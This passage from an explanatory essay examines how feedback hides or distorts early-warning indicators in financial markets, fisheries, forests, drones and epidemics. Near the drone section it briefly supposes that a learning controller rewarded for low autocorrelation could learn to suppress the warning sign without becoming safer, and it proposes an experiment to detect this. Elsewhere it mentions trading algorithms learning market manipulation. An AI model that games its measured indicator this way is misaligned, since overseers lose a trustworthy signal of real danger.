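Both kinds of fund therefore buy after a rise, which raises the price again. Let A be their combined assets and D the amount of buying that would double the price of futures. If news alone raises the price by a, the total rise is a/(1 − b), where b = 2A/D. This has the same form as the stable forecast. With D at $10 billion and A at $2 billion, news that would otherwise raise futures by 10 percent raises them by 17 percent. With A at $4 billion, it raises them by 50 percent. Dealers who sell futures to the funds often hedge by buying S&P 500 options, so the rise spreads to VIX.

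A note issued by Credit Suisse lost more than 90 percent of its value that day, and the bank closed it. The feedback can occur without bad intent, but investors accused Credit Suisse of deliberately worsening the collapse. In 2021 an appeals court allowed part of that claim to proceed.

On 5 August 2024, VIX rose by 180 percent to almost 66 before the US stock market opened, a level it had otherwise reached only in 2008 and 2020. The formula gives the square of VIX, so the weighted sum of option prices must have risen almost eightfold. VIX ended the day around 39.

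Todorov and Vilkov attribute much of the spike to dealers who changed their quotes while few people were trading. In their example, a put has a bid of 5 cents and an ask of 15. If the bid rises to 10 cents and a nervous dealer raises the ask to 30, the midpoint doubles from 10 to 20 cents although nobody has bought anything. Puts with low strikes accounted for about 86 percent of the spike. For some of them, the gap between bid and ask exceeded 80 percent of the midpoint, compared with about 25 percent on other days. Far fewer people trade S&P 500 options before the market opens, and trading volume in these puts that morning was not much higher than usual.

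Cboe accepted that thin trading had contributed to the surge but said fear of contagion justified it, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Spike Isn't That Surprising in Panicked Market* (2024). It also defended its methodology after the BIS analysis appeared (Global Trading, *CBOE hits back at BIS VIX criticisms*). The stress was real. Japan's TOPIX share index fell by 12 percent that day, and investors who had borrowed to trade were selling to repay their debts (Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues, *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024*, 2024). But VIX futures, which are much easier to trade before the opening, rose far less than VIX. This supports Todorov and Vilkov's view that a reading of 66 overstated the volatility traders expected. The closing value of 39 still suggests that a good part of the alarm was justified.

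A misleading VIX reading can still do damage. Todorov and Vilkov warn that a spike can spread through market sentiment and margins, the security traders must post against losses. If brokers demand more margin because VIX is high, their clients may have to sell, which would make the false alarm partly self-fulfilling.

### What makes an indicator cheap to move

The trader in the VIX example gained because the futures position was much larger than the option order needed to move the index. A simple model shows what determines the distortion. Let N be the trader's profit when the indicator moves by one unit, and s the distance that each unit of trading moves it. If q units of trading cost kq²/2, because larger orders get worse prices, the trader's profit is

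Nsq − kq²/2

The trader's net profit is greatest at q = Ns/k, which moves the indicator by Ns²/k. Doubling the position, N, doubles the distortion, and halving the indicator's sensitivity to trading, s, cuts it to a quarter. Goodhart's law predicts that a measure will become less reliable under pressure, and the formula shows how much pressure a given position creates. For LIBOR, k was close to zero because a bank paid nothing to state a different rate, so little limited the distortion besides the trimming of extreme submissions and the fear of discovery.

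In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India accused the US trading firm Jane Street of exploiting such an imbalance in Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. The regulator's main example was 17 January 2024. That morning, Jane Street bought bank shares and futures worth 43.7 billion rupees while it built an options position, about 7.3 times as large, that would gain if the index fell. It sold the shares and futures later in the day. By the regulator's account, the firm lost 0.6 billion rupees on them and made 7.3 billion on the options.

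The regulator barred Jane Street from the market and ordered it to surrender 48.4 billion rupees, about $565 million. Jane Street told its staff that the trades were basic index arbitrage, in which a firm buys shares that are cheap relative to options and sells the options. Arbitrage explains why it bought shares and bet against the index at the same time, but does not by itself explain why the options position was larger, since the two sides are normally about equal. However, a firm can also hold a large options position because it expects prices to fall, without trying to move them.

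The order was provisional, and the regulator let Jane Street trade again in July after it deposited the money. In September Jane Street appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, arguing that the regulator had withheld documents the firm needed for its defence. The tribunal had not ruled by the end of 2025. Regulators in such cases usually have to infer what a firm intended, which may become harder if trading algorithms learn to manipulate markets without being instructed to.

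Exchanges can make an index more expensive to move without having to prove anyone's intent. If a contract settles on the average of 30 one-minute prices instead of a single price, a trader has to push the price in every minute to get the same effect. In the model, averaging makes that effect 30 times as expensive and cuts the distortion to a thirtieth.

Using actual transactions helps too, but it can change what the indicator measures. US markets replaced LIBOR with the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which is calculated from more than $1 trillion of real loans a day, so moving it would be very expensive for a bank. But US government bonds secure those loans, so lenders have little reason to worry about the borrower, and the rate is almost useless for identifying banks in trouble.

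## Lakes, forests and fisheries whose users respond to decline

People who fish a lake or log a forest, and the officials who regulate them, react when the stock shrinks. The users usually have no interest in changing the indicator, unlike traders who push up a settlement value, but these reactions change the ecosystem and with it the statistical signs that ecologists look for. Most of the evidence comes from computer models, in which researchers can switch the human reaction on and off.

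### How late a manager can act

In the simplest case, one manager watches the indicator and can reduce the pressure on the ecosystem. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, asked whether the warning would come early enough to be useful. They modelled the sport fishery of northern Wisconsin's lakes, where large predatory fish eat smaller fish and the smaller fish eat the predators' young. While predators are plentiful, they keep the smaller fish scarce, so most young predators survive. When there are too few predators, the smaller fish multiply and eat so many of the young that the predators cannot recover.

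Two human pressures can cause this shift. Anglers remove adult predators, and people who build houses on the shore clear trees that would otherwise fall into the water and shelter young fish among their branches. A manager can stop the fishing quickly but has to wait decades for new trees. According to Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009), reducing fishing could still prevent a permanent change ten years into the shift, but restoring the shore had to begin at least 45 years before the shift started.

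Late action can work because a lake does not change state as soon as it passes its tipping point. The predators decline slowly at first, and if fishing stops while enough of them remain, the old stable state reappears and their numbers return to it.

The indicators rose strongly only after the shift had begun, which was far too late to save the trees. The mathematics of a fold may explain the delay. Close to the tipping point, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the stress that the system can still absorb, and the variance is inversely proportional to the recovery rate. If stress rises steadily and will reach the tipping point in 100 years, the variance doubles only when 25 years are left. An analyst who measures the variance over the past 20 years sees a smaller rise, because that window includes calmer years.

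| Years left | Current variance (100 years before = 1) | Average over the past 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 45 | 1.49 | 1.35 |
| 25 | 2.00 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.31 |
| 5 | 4.47 | 2.76 |

With 45 years left, the measured variance has risen by about 40 percent. A variance estimated from 20 independent annual readings is typically off by about a third, so the analyst could not distinguish this rise from chance. In Environmental Protection's *Does Nature Have Leading Indicators of Disaster?* (2009), Stephen Carpenter said that policy could change fast enough to prevent damage from overfishing but not from lost habitat.

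Biggs and her co-authors recommended that researchers look for critical levels of the indicators, at which managers should act, instead of trying to detect a rise. This would save the years it takes to establish a trend. But a manager has to know a lake well to say what level is critical there, and the lakes with the best records are often ones that people already manage.

Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, were less optimistic about fast measures. They tested six indicators on a model of a clear lake that turns murky as phosphorus builds up. Even managers who could act quickly and forcefully needed at least 20 years' warning to keep the risk of a shift below 5 percent, and slower or weaker action required exponentially more. The lake's sediment probably explains much of the difference from the fishery, because once the water holds enough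 phosphorus, the sediment releases more of it, whatever the manager does about new pollution.

How quickly the lake recovers also depends on the source of the phosphorus. When Contamin and Ellison shut off a factory's discharge after the shift, the simulated lake cleared fairly soon, but when they stopped fertiliser use instead, the soil kept leaking phosphorus for a long time. If 1 percent of the soil's phosphorus washes into the lake each year, the inflow takes about 70 years to halve after farmers stop adding any.

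*The importance of transient social dynamics for restoring ecosystems beyond ecological tipping points* (2020) simulates a lake together with the people who adapt to its condition. In the simulations, the lake shifts gradually rather than abruptly, and people can slow or even reverse the shift. How long restoration takes depends heavily on delays in making and carrying out policy. These results are more encouraging where a town can order households to improve their sewage treatment than where restoration depends on volunteers, since people who have found other uses for a murky lake have less reason to clean it up.

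### Public opinion and Oregon's forests

In *Early warning signals of regime shifts in coupled human-environment systems* (2016), Chris Bauch and colleagues replaced the manager with a population whose opinions change. They fitted their model to social and ecological data on old-growth forests in Oregon and compared it with a model of the same forest without the people. In the model with people, support for conservation rises and logging falls when the forest is in danger, and both trends reverse when the forest seems safe.

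A simplified model shows what this loop does to a warning. Let F be the share of land covered by forest, and let h be the demand for timber:

dF/dt = F(1 − F) − hF/(F + 0.2)

The first term is regrowth and the second is logging. Forest cover stops changing when (1 − F)(F + 0.2) = h. It settles at 60 percent when h = 0.32 and at 50 percent when h = 0.35. The tipping point is at h = 0.36 and 40 percent cover. With any more logging, the forest disappears.

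Now suppose that a share x of the population supports conservation, and that this support reduces logging from h to h(1 − x). People start supporting conservation while forest cover is below 50 percent and stop while it is above. If demand is high enough for anyone to start, forest cover can stay constant only at 50 percent, where logging is 0.35.

| Demand for timber | Share who support conservation | Forest cover | Cover if nobody reacted |
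|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.35 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.40 | 12.5% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 30% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Without the supporters, the forest would be gone at a demand of 0.40. With them, it survives twice the highest demand it could otherwise withstand at 50 percent cover. But logging stays at 97 percent of the highest level the forest can withstand, so a drought that slowed regrowth by 3 percent could make it collapse unless people's opinions changed in time. Bauch and colleagues call such a system "doomed to criticality". Whenever the forest moves away from the threshold, people become less concerned and log more, which pushes it back towards the threshold.

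The safety margin depends on when people start to worry. Under a fixed level of logging, forest cover of 35 percent is already past the tipping point. If people joined the supporters only when cover fell below 35 percent, forest and opinion could not settle there, because any small swing around that point would grow.

Bauch and colleagues also found that the human reaction can weaken the warning signal. In the simplified model, forest cover stays at 50 percent while demand doubles from 0.35 to 0.70. If random shocks hit only the forest, the variance of its cover also stays constant, so an analyst watching for a rise will not see one, even though the variance is about 4.5 times as high as in a forest with 80 percent cover. Quicker reactions can even reduce the variance, as feedback control does in machines.

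When a warning signal does appear in the Oregon model, it may precede either an era of conservation or the collapse of both the forest and the movement to protect it. Both outcomes are possible because people tend to adopt the views of those around them, so opinion has its own tipping points. Near one of these, a little more concern about the forest may spread until almost everyone supports conservation. Near another, a small increase in the cost of conservation may drive away some supporters, whose departure persuades the rest to give up, and the loggers return. Before either shift, the balance between opinion and forest recovers more slowly from disturbances. An analyst who sees this slowing can tell that the balance is fragile but still has to find out which way opinion is moving.

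### Profits as a warning, and rescues that look like recovery

If people's reactions hide the danger in ecological data, measuring those reactions may reveal it. In the forest example, measurements of forest cover alone would show no change as demand rose, but polls would show support for conservation climbing from zero to half the population.

Richter and Dakos (2015), in *Profit fluctuations signal eroding resilience of natural resources*, looked for warning signs in the incomes of resource users. In their model, members of a community share a resource that can collapse. Each is tempted to take too much, but a norm of restraint spreads through personal contact. Changes in the environment or the economy can destroy the norm, the resource or both. Whatever the cause, simple economic data such as individual profits could reveal a coming collapse.

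Profit is a useful indicator because it magnifies changes in the stock. Suppose a boat catches 100 tonnes of fish, sells them for $1,000 a tonne and has costs of $80,000, which leaves a profit of $20,000. If the stock and the catch shrink by 5 percent, the profit falls by 25 percent. At a catch of 90 tonnes the profit is only $10,000, and another 5 percent fall in the catch reduces it by 45 percent. Fluctuations in profit therefore grow relative to its average as the fishery declines. But a rise in fuel prices has the same effect on a healthy fishery, so an analyst would have to separate changes in costs from changes in the catch.

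Richter and Dakos also found that resource users can confuse the signal by attempting a rescue shortly before the collapse, which an observer may mistake for stabilisation. In the forest example, if loggers reduce their harvest from 0.35 to 0.32, cover rises from 50 to 60 percent and the variance falls by about half. Both readings are accurate, because the forest is more resilient while the restraint lasts, but they don't show how long it will last. If the agreement breaks down and the harvest rises to 0.37, the forest will collapse after a period in which every indicator improved.

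*Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere*, a review, reports that in many models social signals predict shifts much better than environmental ones. It suggests monitoring ecosystems through social media and economic data, which people produce in huge quantities and in real time. The claim is plausible, but it rests on models whose builders decided how strongly opinion responds to the ecosystem and could observe opinion without error. Real opinion also responds to elections, unemployment and other news. If a fisheries agency based catch limits on posts or reported profits, Goodhart's law would apply to them too.

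Ecological warning signals also have limits outside models, as the title of *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* states. In fisheries that collapsed, catches became more variable and stayed that way, rather than being unusually variable only around the collapse. This pattern fits the direct effects of fishing better than it fits critical slowing down. A fishery with more variable catches may therefore be in danger, but for a different reason than the usual theory gives. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* calls for monitoring human pressures alongside the state of the ecosystem. In the forest example, that would mean recording the demand for timber as well as the trees.

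### Exploitation controlled by the variance

The people in these models react to the ecosystem or to one another. García Cantú Ros, Fluschnik and Kropp (2014), in *Variance-based control of regime shifts*, studied what happens when the warning indicator itself sets the level of exploitation. Let x be the state of the ecosystem and s the stress that its users put on it:

dx/dt = 1.5x − x³ + s

The healthy state has negative values of x and disappears when s rises above 0.71. The degraded state has positive values of x and disappears only when s falls below −0.71. When s is between −0.71 and 0.71, the ecosystem can be in either state.

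Stress changes according to the variance V of x, measured over a window of recent time:

ds/dt = 0.1 × (1 − 2Vᵅ/(Vᵅ + 0.01ᵅ))

Stress rises at a rate of 0.1 while the variance V is well below the limit of 0.01, and falls at the same rate while V is well above it. The larger the exponent α, the more sharply the response changes near the limit. When V is 20 percent above the limit, stress falls at 9 percent of the maximum rate with α = 1, 43 percent with α = 5 and 95 percent with α = 20.

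García Cantú Ros and colleagues first ran the model without random shocks and changed only the length of the window. With a window of 10 time units, the ecosystem passes the tipping point and jumps to the degraded state. The jump produces a high variance, so stress begins to fall. But the ecosystem soon settles in its new state, and the jump drops out of the measurement. The variance then goes back below the limit, because a murky lake can fluctuate as little as a clear one, and stress rises again without end.

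With a window of 11, the jump affects the measurement just long enough for stress to fall below −0.71. The ecosystem then returns to its healthy state, the fluctuations die down, and exploitation resumes until the next collapse. This cycle repeats indefinitely. With a window of 35, the ecosystem fluctuates irregularly within the healthy state and does not collapse.

These runs had no random shocks, so all of the variance came from the movement of x as stress changed. If x drifts steadily over a distance d during the window, its variance is d²/12, so a drift of about 0.35 is enough to reach the limit. To drift that far, x has to move at 0.035 per time unit with a window of 10, but at only 0.010 with a window of 35. A longer window can therefore detect a slower approach to the tipping point. In the fishery example a long window delayed the warning, but there the analyst was measuring random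 fluctuations around a trend. Removing the trend here, as analysts usually do, would discard the signal that keeps the ecosystem safe.

The team then added random shocks and scored each rule by how much exploitation it allowed in the healthy state, with a penalty for large swings. Shocks generally improved the scores of moderate and sharp responses, and windows that had led to repeated collapses without shocks often worked well with them. Weak responses scored poorly throughout. The score leaves out the cost to fishers of stopping and restarting, which could make a rule with frequent closures unattractive. The results also assume shocks of constant strength. If storms became more violent, the rule would restrict fishing needlessly.

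In a second model, crossing the tipping point leads to regular oscillations instead of a jump to another state. No setting the team tried prevented the crossing. The rule could only limit the oscillations or suppress them for a while.

### Where to set the alarm

García Cantú Ros and colleagues kept the limit on the variance at 0.01 and left the effect of other values for later work. *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (Diekert, Heyen and colleagues, 2025) examines how to choose such a limit. In its model, a scientific agency calculates an indicator that rises as a tipping point approaches, and sounds an alarm if the indicator exceeds a trigger value. Decision-makers, who do not know where the tipping point is, choose how much to harvest, see whether the alarm sounds, and choose again.

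According to the University of Augsburg, where Florian Diekert works, the existence of a warning system makes decision-makers more cautious at first. If an alarm follows, it confirms that they were right to be careful. If none follows, they conclude that the tipping point is probably far away and may take more risk. The total risk of tipping can then be higher than it would be without the system.

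Suppose a fishery can safely yield 65 tonnes a year. There is a 30 percent chance that its tipping point is close, in which case a catch of 90 tonnes would destroy the stock and leave the fishers with nothing. Otherwise, it can yield 90. Without a warning system, fishing at 90 yields an average of 63 tonnes, so the managers stay at 65. With a warning system, they stay at 65 if the alarm sounds and go up to 90 if it does not. Lowering the alarm's trigger value detects more of the close tipping points but also causes more false alarms.

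| Trigger value | Close tipping points detected | False alarms when the tipping point is far | Average catch | Risk of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning system | – | – | 65 | 0% |
| High | 67% | 0% | 76 | 10% |
| Medium | 90% | 20% | 77 | 3% |
| Low | 99% | 60% | 72 | 0.3% |

Every version of the system raises the average catch but also creates a risk of collapse where there was none. The managers are acting sensibly, because a nearby tipping point is less likely when no alarm sounds. If they had been fishing at 90 from the start, the same alarms would have reduced the risk from 30 percent to the figures in the table. Whether a warning system makes a fishery safer therefore depends on how cautious its managers would be without one.

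The high trigger value is a poor choice for everybody because the medium one gives a larger catch at less risk. Moving from the medium value to the low one reduces the risk further but also reduces the catch. Diekert and colleagues conclude more generally that the best trigger value lies between the one that adds the most economic value and the one that reduces risk the most, depending on how the decision-makers weigh the two. A fishing cooperative and a conservation agency could read the same indicator, agree on all the probabilities and still prefer different trigger values.

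## Drones and other machines under feedback control

An autopilot corrects an aircraft many times a second, whereas a fisheries manager who acts on an indicator may change the catch once a year. The autopilot needs no warning indicator because it responds directly to the aircraft's motion. But its corrections suppress the wide, slow fluctuations that would reveal a loss of stability. Engineers have recently used drones with damaged propellers to look for warning signs in the controller's actions instead.

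### How a controller hides slowing down

Feedback gain is how strongly a controller pushes back against a deviation. Suppose a controller with gain K acts on the simplest noisy system, with deviation x, recovery rate λ and noise σ:

dx = −(λ + K)x dt + σ dW

The controller adds K to the system's own recovery rate λ, so the variance of x is σ²/(2(λ + K)). With σ = 1 and K = 2, a fall in λ from 1 to 0.1 raises the variance only from 0.17 to 0.24. Without the controller, it would rise from 0.5 to 5. The autocorrelation over one time unit rises from 0.05 to 0.12 with the controller, compared with 0.37 to 0.90 without it.

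If the gain rises as λ falls, the decline can disappear from x. At λ = 0.1, a gain of 2.9 keeps λ + K at 3, so neither the variance nor the autocorrelation of x changes. But the controller's push at any moment is Kx, and the variance of that push rises from 0.67 to 1.40. An analyst who records the push can therefore see a decline that x does not show. In this simple model, only the variance of the push helps, because the push is a multiple of x and has the same autocorrelation.

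A controller can stabilize even a system whose λ is negative, meaning that deviations grow if nothing pushes back. In the next table, λ + K is always 3. The two variances assume a controller with unlimited force and no delay. The last two columns show the controller's limits if its push cannot exceed 5, or if it reacts late.

| Recovery rate λ | Gain K | Variance of x | Variance of the push | Largest deviation it can correct with a push of 5 | Longest delay before it becomes unstable |
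|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.67 | Any | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.17 | 1.40 | Any | 0.55 |
| −1 | 4 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 5 | 0.34 |
| −2 | 5 | 0.17 | 4.17 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At λ = −2, a deviation of 2.5 grows at a rate of 5, the most the controller can offset. If a gust moves the system by 3, the controller can therefore bring it back in the third row but not in the fourth. The earlier record of x would have given little warning, because the limit on the push raises the variance in the fourth row only to about 0.18.

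Delay causes trouble because the controller corrects for a deviation that has since changed. If the delay is long enough, the correction arrives when the system is already swinging back and makes the next swing larger. A gradually lengthening delay gives some warning because the swings take longer to die away. If a fault suddenly adds a delay of 0.3, the system in the third row stays stable, but the one in the fourth becomes unstable.

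### When stronger control slows recovery

In the simple model, a higher gain always speeds up recovery, but it can slow recovery when the actuator, the device that carries out the controller's commands, responds slowly. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) simulated a weight on a spring with an actuator that takes several seconds to respond. Their equations give a recovery rate of 0.37 at a gain of 0.5, 0.22 at a gain of 1.5, and 0.09 at a gain of 3. Above a gain of 4.59, the weight's swings keep growing. In the simulations, autocorrelation rose as the gain approached this limit, so critical slowing down reappeared in the controlled quantity itself.

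At a gain of 3, the system could tolerate about another 0.6 seconds of delay, according to Van Beers and colleagues' equations. They therefore overstate the danger when they add that any extra delay would make it unstable.

In another of their examples, a slightly slow actuator and a sensor that exaggerates certain vibrations are each harmless alone and would pass separate tests, but together they cause instability. They cite the fatal crash of Sriwijaya Air flight 182 in January 2021 as a real case of this. Investigators concluded that faults had built up in the aircraft and that its control systems overcompensated and reacted late.

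*Precursors for Critical Transitions* (Abed, 2012) describes a model of an electricity generator that becomes unstable when the gain of its excitation control, which regulates its voltage, exceeds a critical value.

### Flights with damaged propellers

Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues reported their flight experiments in July 2026. They explain in *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (2026) that a damaged propeller shakes the drone, the motion sensor picks up the shaking, and the controller overcorrects. Software filters remove much of the vibration but add delay.

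The main drone consistently lost control at about 30 percent blade damage, when its rotor speeds oscillated wildly and it shot upwards. At 15 percent, it occasionally lost control in demanding manoeuvres. At 10 percent, it followed its course almost as closely as an undamaged drone, so the weakness did not show in its flight path.

The researchers analysed 247 flights of about a minute each, with one propeller damaged at a time. The drone hovered, flew in circles or flew between the corners of a box, sometimes in the wind from a large fan. The researchers measured rotor speeds, which reflect the controller's commands, and calculated their lag-1 autocorrelation over windows of 0.6 seconds. For each flight, they took the median autocorrelation for each of the four rotors.

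| Blade damage | Flights | Chance that a value exceeds one from an undamaged drone | Typical rise in autocorrelation | Rise relative to the interquartile range of undamaged values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 105 | 59% | 0.006 | 0.26 |
| 15% | 92 | 76% | 0.027 | 1.14 |

A chance of 50 percent would mean no difference, so the effect at 10 percent damage is small. If the values follow normal distributions with equal spread, an alarm that wrongly sounds for 5 percent of undamaged values would catch about 9 percent of the values at 10 percent damage and 26 percent at 15 percent. An operator could do better by combining several flights. Looking at each rotor separately could also help, because the pooled figures include the three healthy rotors, whose autocorrelation changed little in the flights that the paper shows rotor by rotor.

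The statistical tests treat the four values from a flight as independent, although one controller drives all four rotors. If the four values contained no more information than one, the test statistics would be about half as large. The result at 10 percent damage would then be only just significant, at 1.9, while the result at 15 percent would still be very strong, at 6.2.

The 247 flights also exclude those that ended in a crash. At 15 percent damage, the drone lost control so often in some manoeuvres that the team could not complete the planned five flights. Leaving out the crashes probably makes the rise in autocorrelation look smaller than it was. It also means that the experiment shows a difference between damage levels, but not that an alarm would have sounded in time to warn of a particular crash.

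The indicator revealed a weakness not apparent from the drone's design. Damage to a rear propeller raised autocorrelation more than damage to a front one, most likely because the battery sits at the back and the rear rotors work harder. Damage on the left had a somewhat larger effect than damage on the right at the 15 percent level, and the rear left motor ran 5°C warmer than the others.

Wind made the signal harder to read because it changes the disturbances that the drone has to correct. Van Beers and colleagues found it difficult to tell the effect of wind from that of 10 percent damage. At 15 percent damage, the readings were almost the same with and without wind. Engineers could reduce the confusion by adding their own disturbance. Abed reports that engineers have sent test signals of 20 and 125 megawatts through large power networks to study how the networks oscillate.

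A second, similar drone, with a human pilot and different software, could hover with 55 percent damage. Its software relies less on the sensor that picks up the shaking. The amount of damage a drone can withstand therefore depends on its controller, and an inspector who measured only the propeller could not tell how close the drone was to losing control. Over 120 flights, the second drone's autocorrelation also rose with damage.

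### A pendulum that looks steady

*Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (van Beers, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) tested the idea on a simulated pendulum, which a controller keeps upright by pushing the cart it stands on. The team multiplied the force that tips the pendulum over and ran 100 simulations at each level.

| Destabilising force (normal = 1) | Average error in the angle | Autocorrelation of the actuator signal | Pendulums that fell |
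|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17° | 0.73 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.14° | 0.74 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.16° | 0.79 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0.59° | 0.83 | 0% |
| 3 | 31° | – | 98% |

The pendulum tracked the upright position slightly better at twice the normal force than at half the normal force. The tracking errors were well below the simulated angle sensor's noise of about 0.6°, so an operator watching the angle would have noticed nothing. Meanwhile, the autocorrelation of the actuator signal had risen from 0.74 to 0.79.

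The controller plans each push with an internal model of the pendulum. The team gave that model the correct destabilising force, so the controller could push harder as the force grew, much as K rises to offset a fall in λ. But the internal model left out the actuator's lag of about 33 milliseconds. In the simple model without lag, autocorrelation would not have shown the stronger pushes, so the lag probably explains part of the rise here.

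Van Beers and colleagues advise measuring the actuator and removing its slow movements from the signal, since these are mostly ordinary corrections. For the pendulum, they filtered out much of the movement slower than about six cycles per second and calculated autocorrelation over a 0.32-second window. These choices make the indicator sensitive to fast oscillations but can hide an instability that develops slowly, for which they suggest a longer window.

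In simulations, a drone could still hover after losing 90 percent of the thrust in one rotor, but after losing 80 percent it lost control whenever it tried to fly a figure of eight. Autocorrelation measured during calm hover was already higher at 80 percent, so an operator could have detected the problem before attempting the manoeuvre.

Results from real flights were more mixed. With a thrust loss of 21.5 percent, autocorrelation was higher in the hover, and of the five figure-of-eight flights, three crashed and two repeatedly shot upwards. With a loss of 14.5 percent, the hover readings looked normal and the drone flew the figure of eight well, but higher autocorrelation during that manoeuvre showed that it had become less stable. A normal reading in calm flight therefore does not guarantee a normal safety margin in a harder manoeuvre. The real drone also failed at a much smaller loss of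 thrust than the simulated one, which van Beers and colleagues expected because the simulation left out the vibrations of a damaged blade.

### What a single reading leaves open

An operator needs readings from a healthy machine for comparison. If the machine was already close to instability when it left the factory, it may fail before the indicator has moved much. The readings also have to be taken under similar conditions. In a second pendulum experiment, the normal set-up gave an autocorrelation of 0.71 instead of 0.74, although the only difference the paper describes is that the cart started in the centre instead of 10 centimetres away. The 0.03 gap is more than half the rise that signalled a doubled force.

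A reading also does not show how close the machine is to failure. In the second experiment, the team made the cart lighter, so it moved faster than the controller could manage. With a 0.2-kilogram cart, autocorrelation reached 0.79 and one pendulum in 100 fell, whereas none had fallen at the same reading in the first experiment. The indicator does not identify the cause of the instability either, so an operator who sees it rise may know only that the machine needs an inspection.

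Van Beers and colleagues say that finding the right variable to measure is an open problem for many real systems. They recommend measuring the controller's output, but some machines do not record it accurately or often enough.

Warning indicators are also limited by how quickly a system changes. A part that breaks instantly doesn't show any slowing down beforehand that an indicator could detect. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) studied a thermoacoustic system, in which heat and sound can reinforce each other, and found that faster changes in operating conditions shortened the warning. Very fast changes may leave too little time to act. In the pendulum experiment, every pendulum on the lightest cart (0.1 kilograms) fell, after an average of 0.59 seconds. Collecting the data for a single measurement window would have taken more than half of that time.

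### Controllers that respond to the indicator

In all of these experiments, the controller reacted to the machine's motion, not to the autocorrelation. For the main flight experiments, the team calculated the indicator afterwards from recorded data. Electronics For You's *Nature inspired AI helps drones predict failures before they crash* reports that the system helped damaged drones adapt in real time, but the published experiments did not test this. Van Beers and colleagues present it as a possibility for future controllers, which could become more cautious when the reading is high, even before the cause is identified, as people do when an ankle hurts.

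A controller that reads the indicator creates a second feedback loop, which has a delay because measuring autocorrelation takes time. In simulations by García Cantú Ros and colleagues, where the variance determines whether stress on the system rises or falls, the results depended heavily on the length of the measurement window. When they added random shocks to the control rule in their model with two stable states, the rule needed a longer window to work well. A drone has less time to respond than a lake does, so a window long enough to give a reliable reading may be too long to prevent a crash.

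Van Beers and colleagues suggest using the indicator to teach a learning controller which actions reduce stability. If training simply rewarded low autocorrelation, the controller might learn to lower the reading without making the machine any safer. Goodhart's law would then apply even though the controller had no intent to deceive. In the pendulum example, random jitter with only 7 percent of the actuator signal's variance would bring autocorrelation from 0.79 back to 0.74 if it showed up in the measured signal, even though the destabilising force would still be twice its normal level.

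Unlike ecologists and bank supervisors, engineers can design the warning along with the machine. Abed describes a jet whose wings rock before it goes out of control. A pilot can feel the rocking and ease off. A learning controller that smoothed out the rocking for comfort would remove that warning.

Researchers could test whether an indicator still works after such learning by training some controllers with access to it and others without, then damaging the propellers of both groups' drones in small steps. If autocorrelation rose before loss of control only in the group without access, they would know that the controllers with access had learned to suppress the sign.

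## Epidemics whose case counts the public reads

A population that follows the news of an epidemic behaves a little like a machine under feedback control, because people stay at home when deaths rise and go out again when deaths fall. But nobody designed this feedback, and it depends on figures that are days or weeks old. It can keep an epidemic at its threshold for months, and it can mask the signs that epidemiologists would use to find that threshold or produce false ones.

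### One new infection per case

The standard epidemic model divides people into those who can still catch the disease (the susceptible), those who are infectious, and those who have recovered or died. Let S be the susceptible share of the population and I the infectious share:

dI/dt = βSI − γI

β is the rate at which infectious people pass on the disease, and γ is the rate at which they stop being infectious. The basic reproduction number, R₀ = β/γ, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. As people become immune, this average falls to R₀S, and infections grow only while it is above one. If R₀ = 2.5 and nobody reacts to the epidemic, it peaks when 60 percent of people have caught the disease and ends when about 89 percent have.

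Critical slowing down occurs near this threshold. If each case causes R new cases and R is below one, an outbreak started by a traveller shrinks at the rate γ(1 − R). With an infectious period of six days, it halves every 8 days if R is 0.5 and every 42 days if R is 0.9. Case counts should therefore fluctuate more widely and more slowly as vaccination falls and the disease comes closer to returning. *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems* reports such signs in simulations of a measles-like disease as vaccine uptake falls from 92 to 70 percent. Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues (2022) noted in *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination* that few studies had documented critical slowing down in real disease data.

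### Plateaus

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, let people respond to the daily death rate δ. In their model, transmission falls from β to

β/(1 + (δ/δc)ᵏ)

The constant δc is the death rate at which people's caution halves transmission, and k measures how sharply they respond around that level. Early in the epidemic, while nearly everyone is susceptible, deaths settle where each case causes exactly one new case. This requires 1 + (δ/δc)ᵏ = R₀, which gives

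δ = δc(R₀ − 1)^(1/k)

For R₀ = 2.5 and k = 2, the plateau is at 1.22δc. If a population of 10 million halves its transmission at 50 deaths a day, deaths settle near 61 a day. When they fall below 61, people relax and infections grow again. If one infection in 100 is fatal, 61 deaths a day correspond to about 6,100 new infections, and at that pace 60 percent of people would catch the disease in 2.7 years. The public's response therefore keeps the epidemic at its threshold, much as public opinion keeps the forest near its limit in the Oregon model.

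The table gives the death rate on the plateau as a multiple of δc.

| R₀ | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 2.5 | 1.50 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

When people respond sharply (k = 4), doubling R₀ from 2.5 to 5 raises daily deaths by only 28 percent. The death count then depends more on how many deaths people will tolerate than on how contagious the disease is. A more contagious variant would mainly change how much people stay at home, just as a drone's growing instability shows up in its controller's commands.

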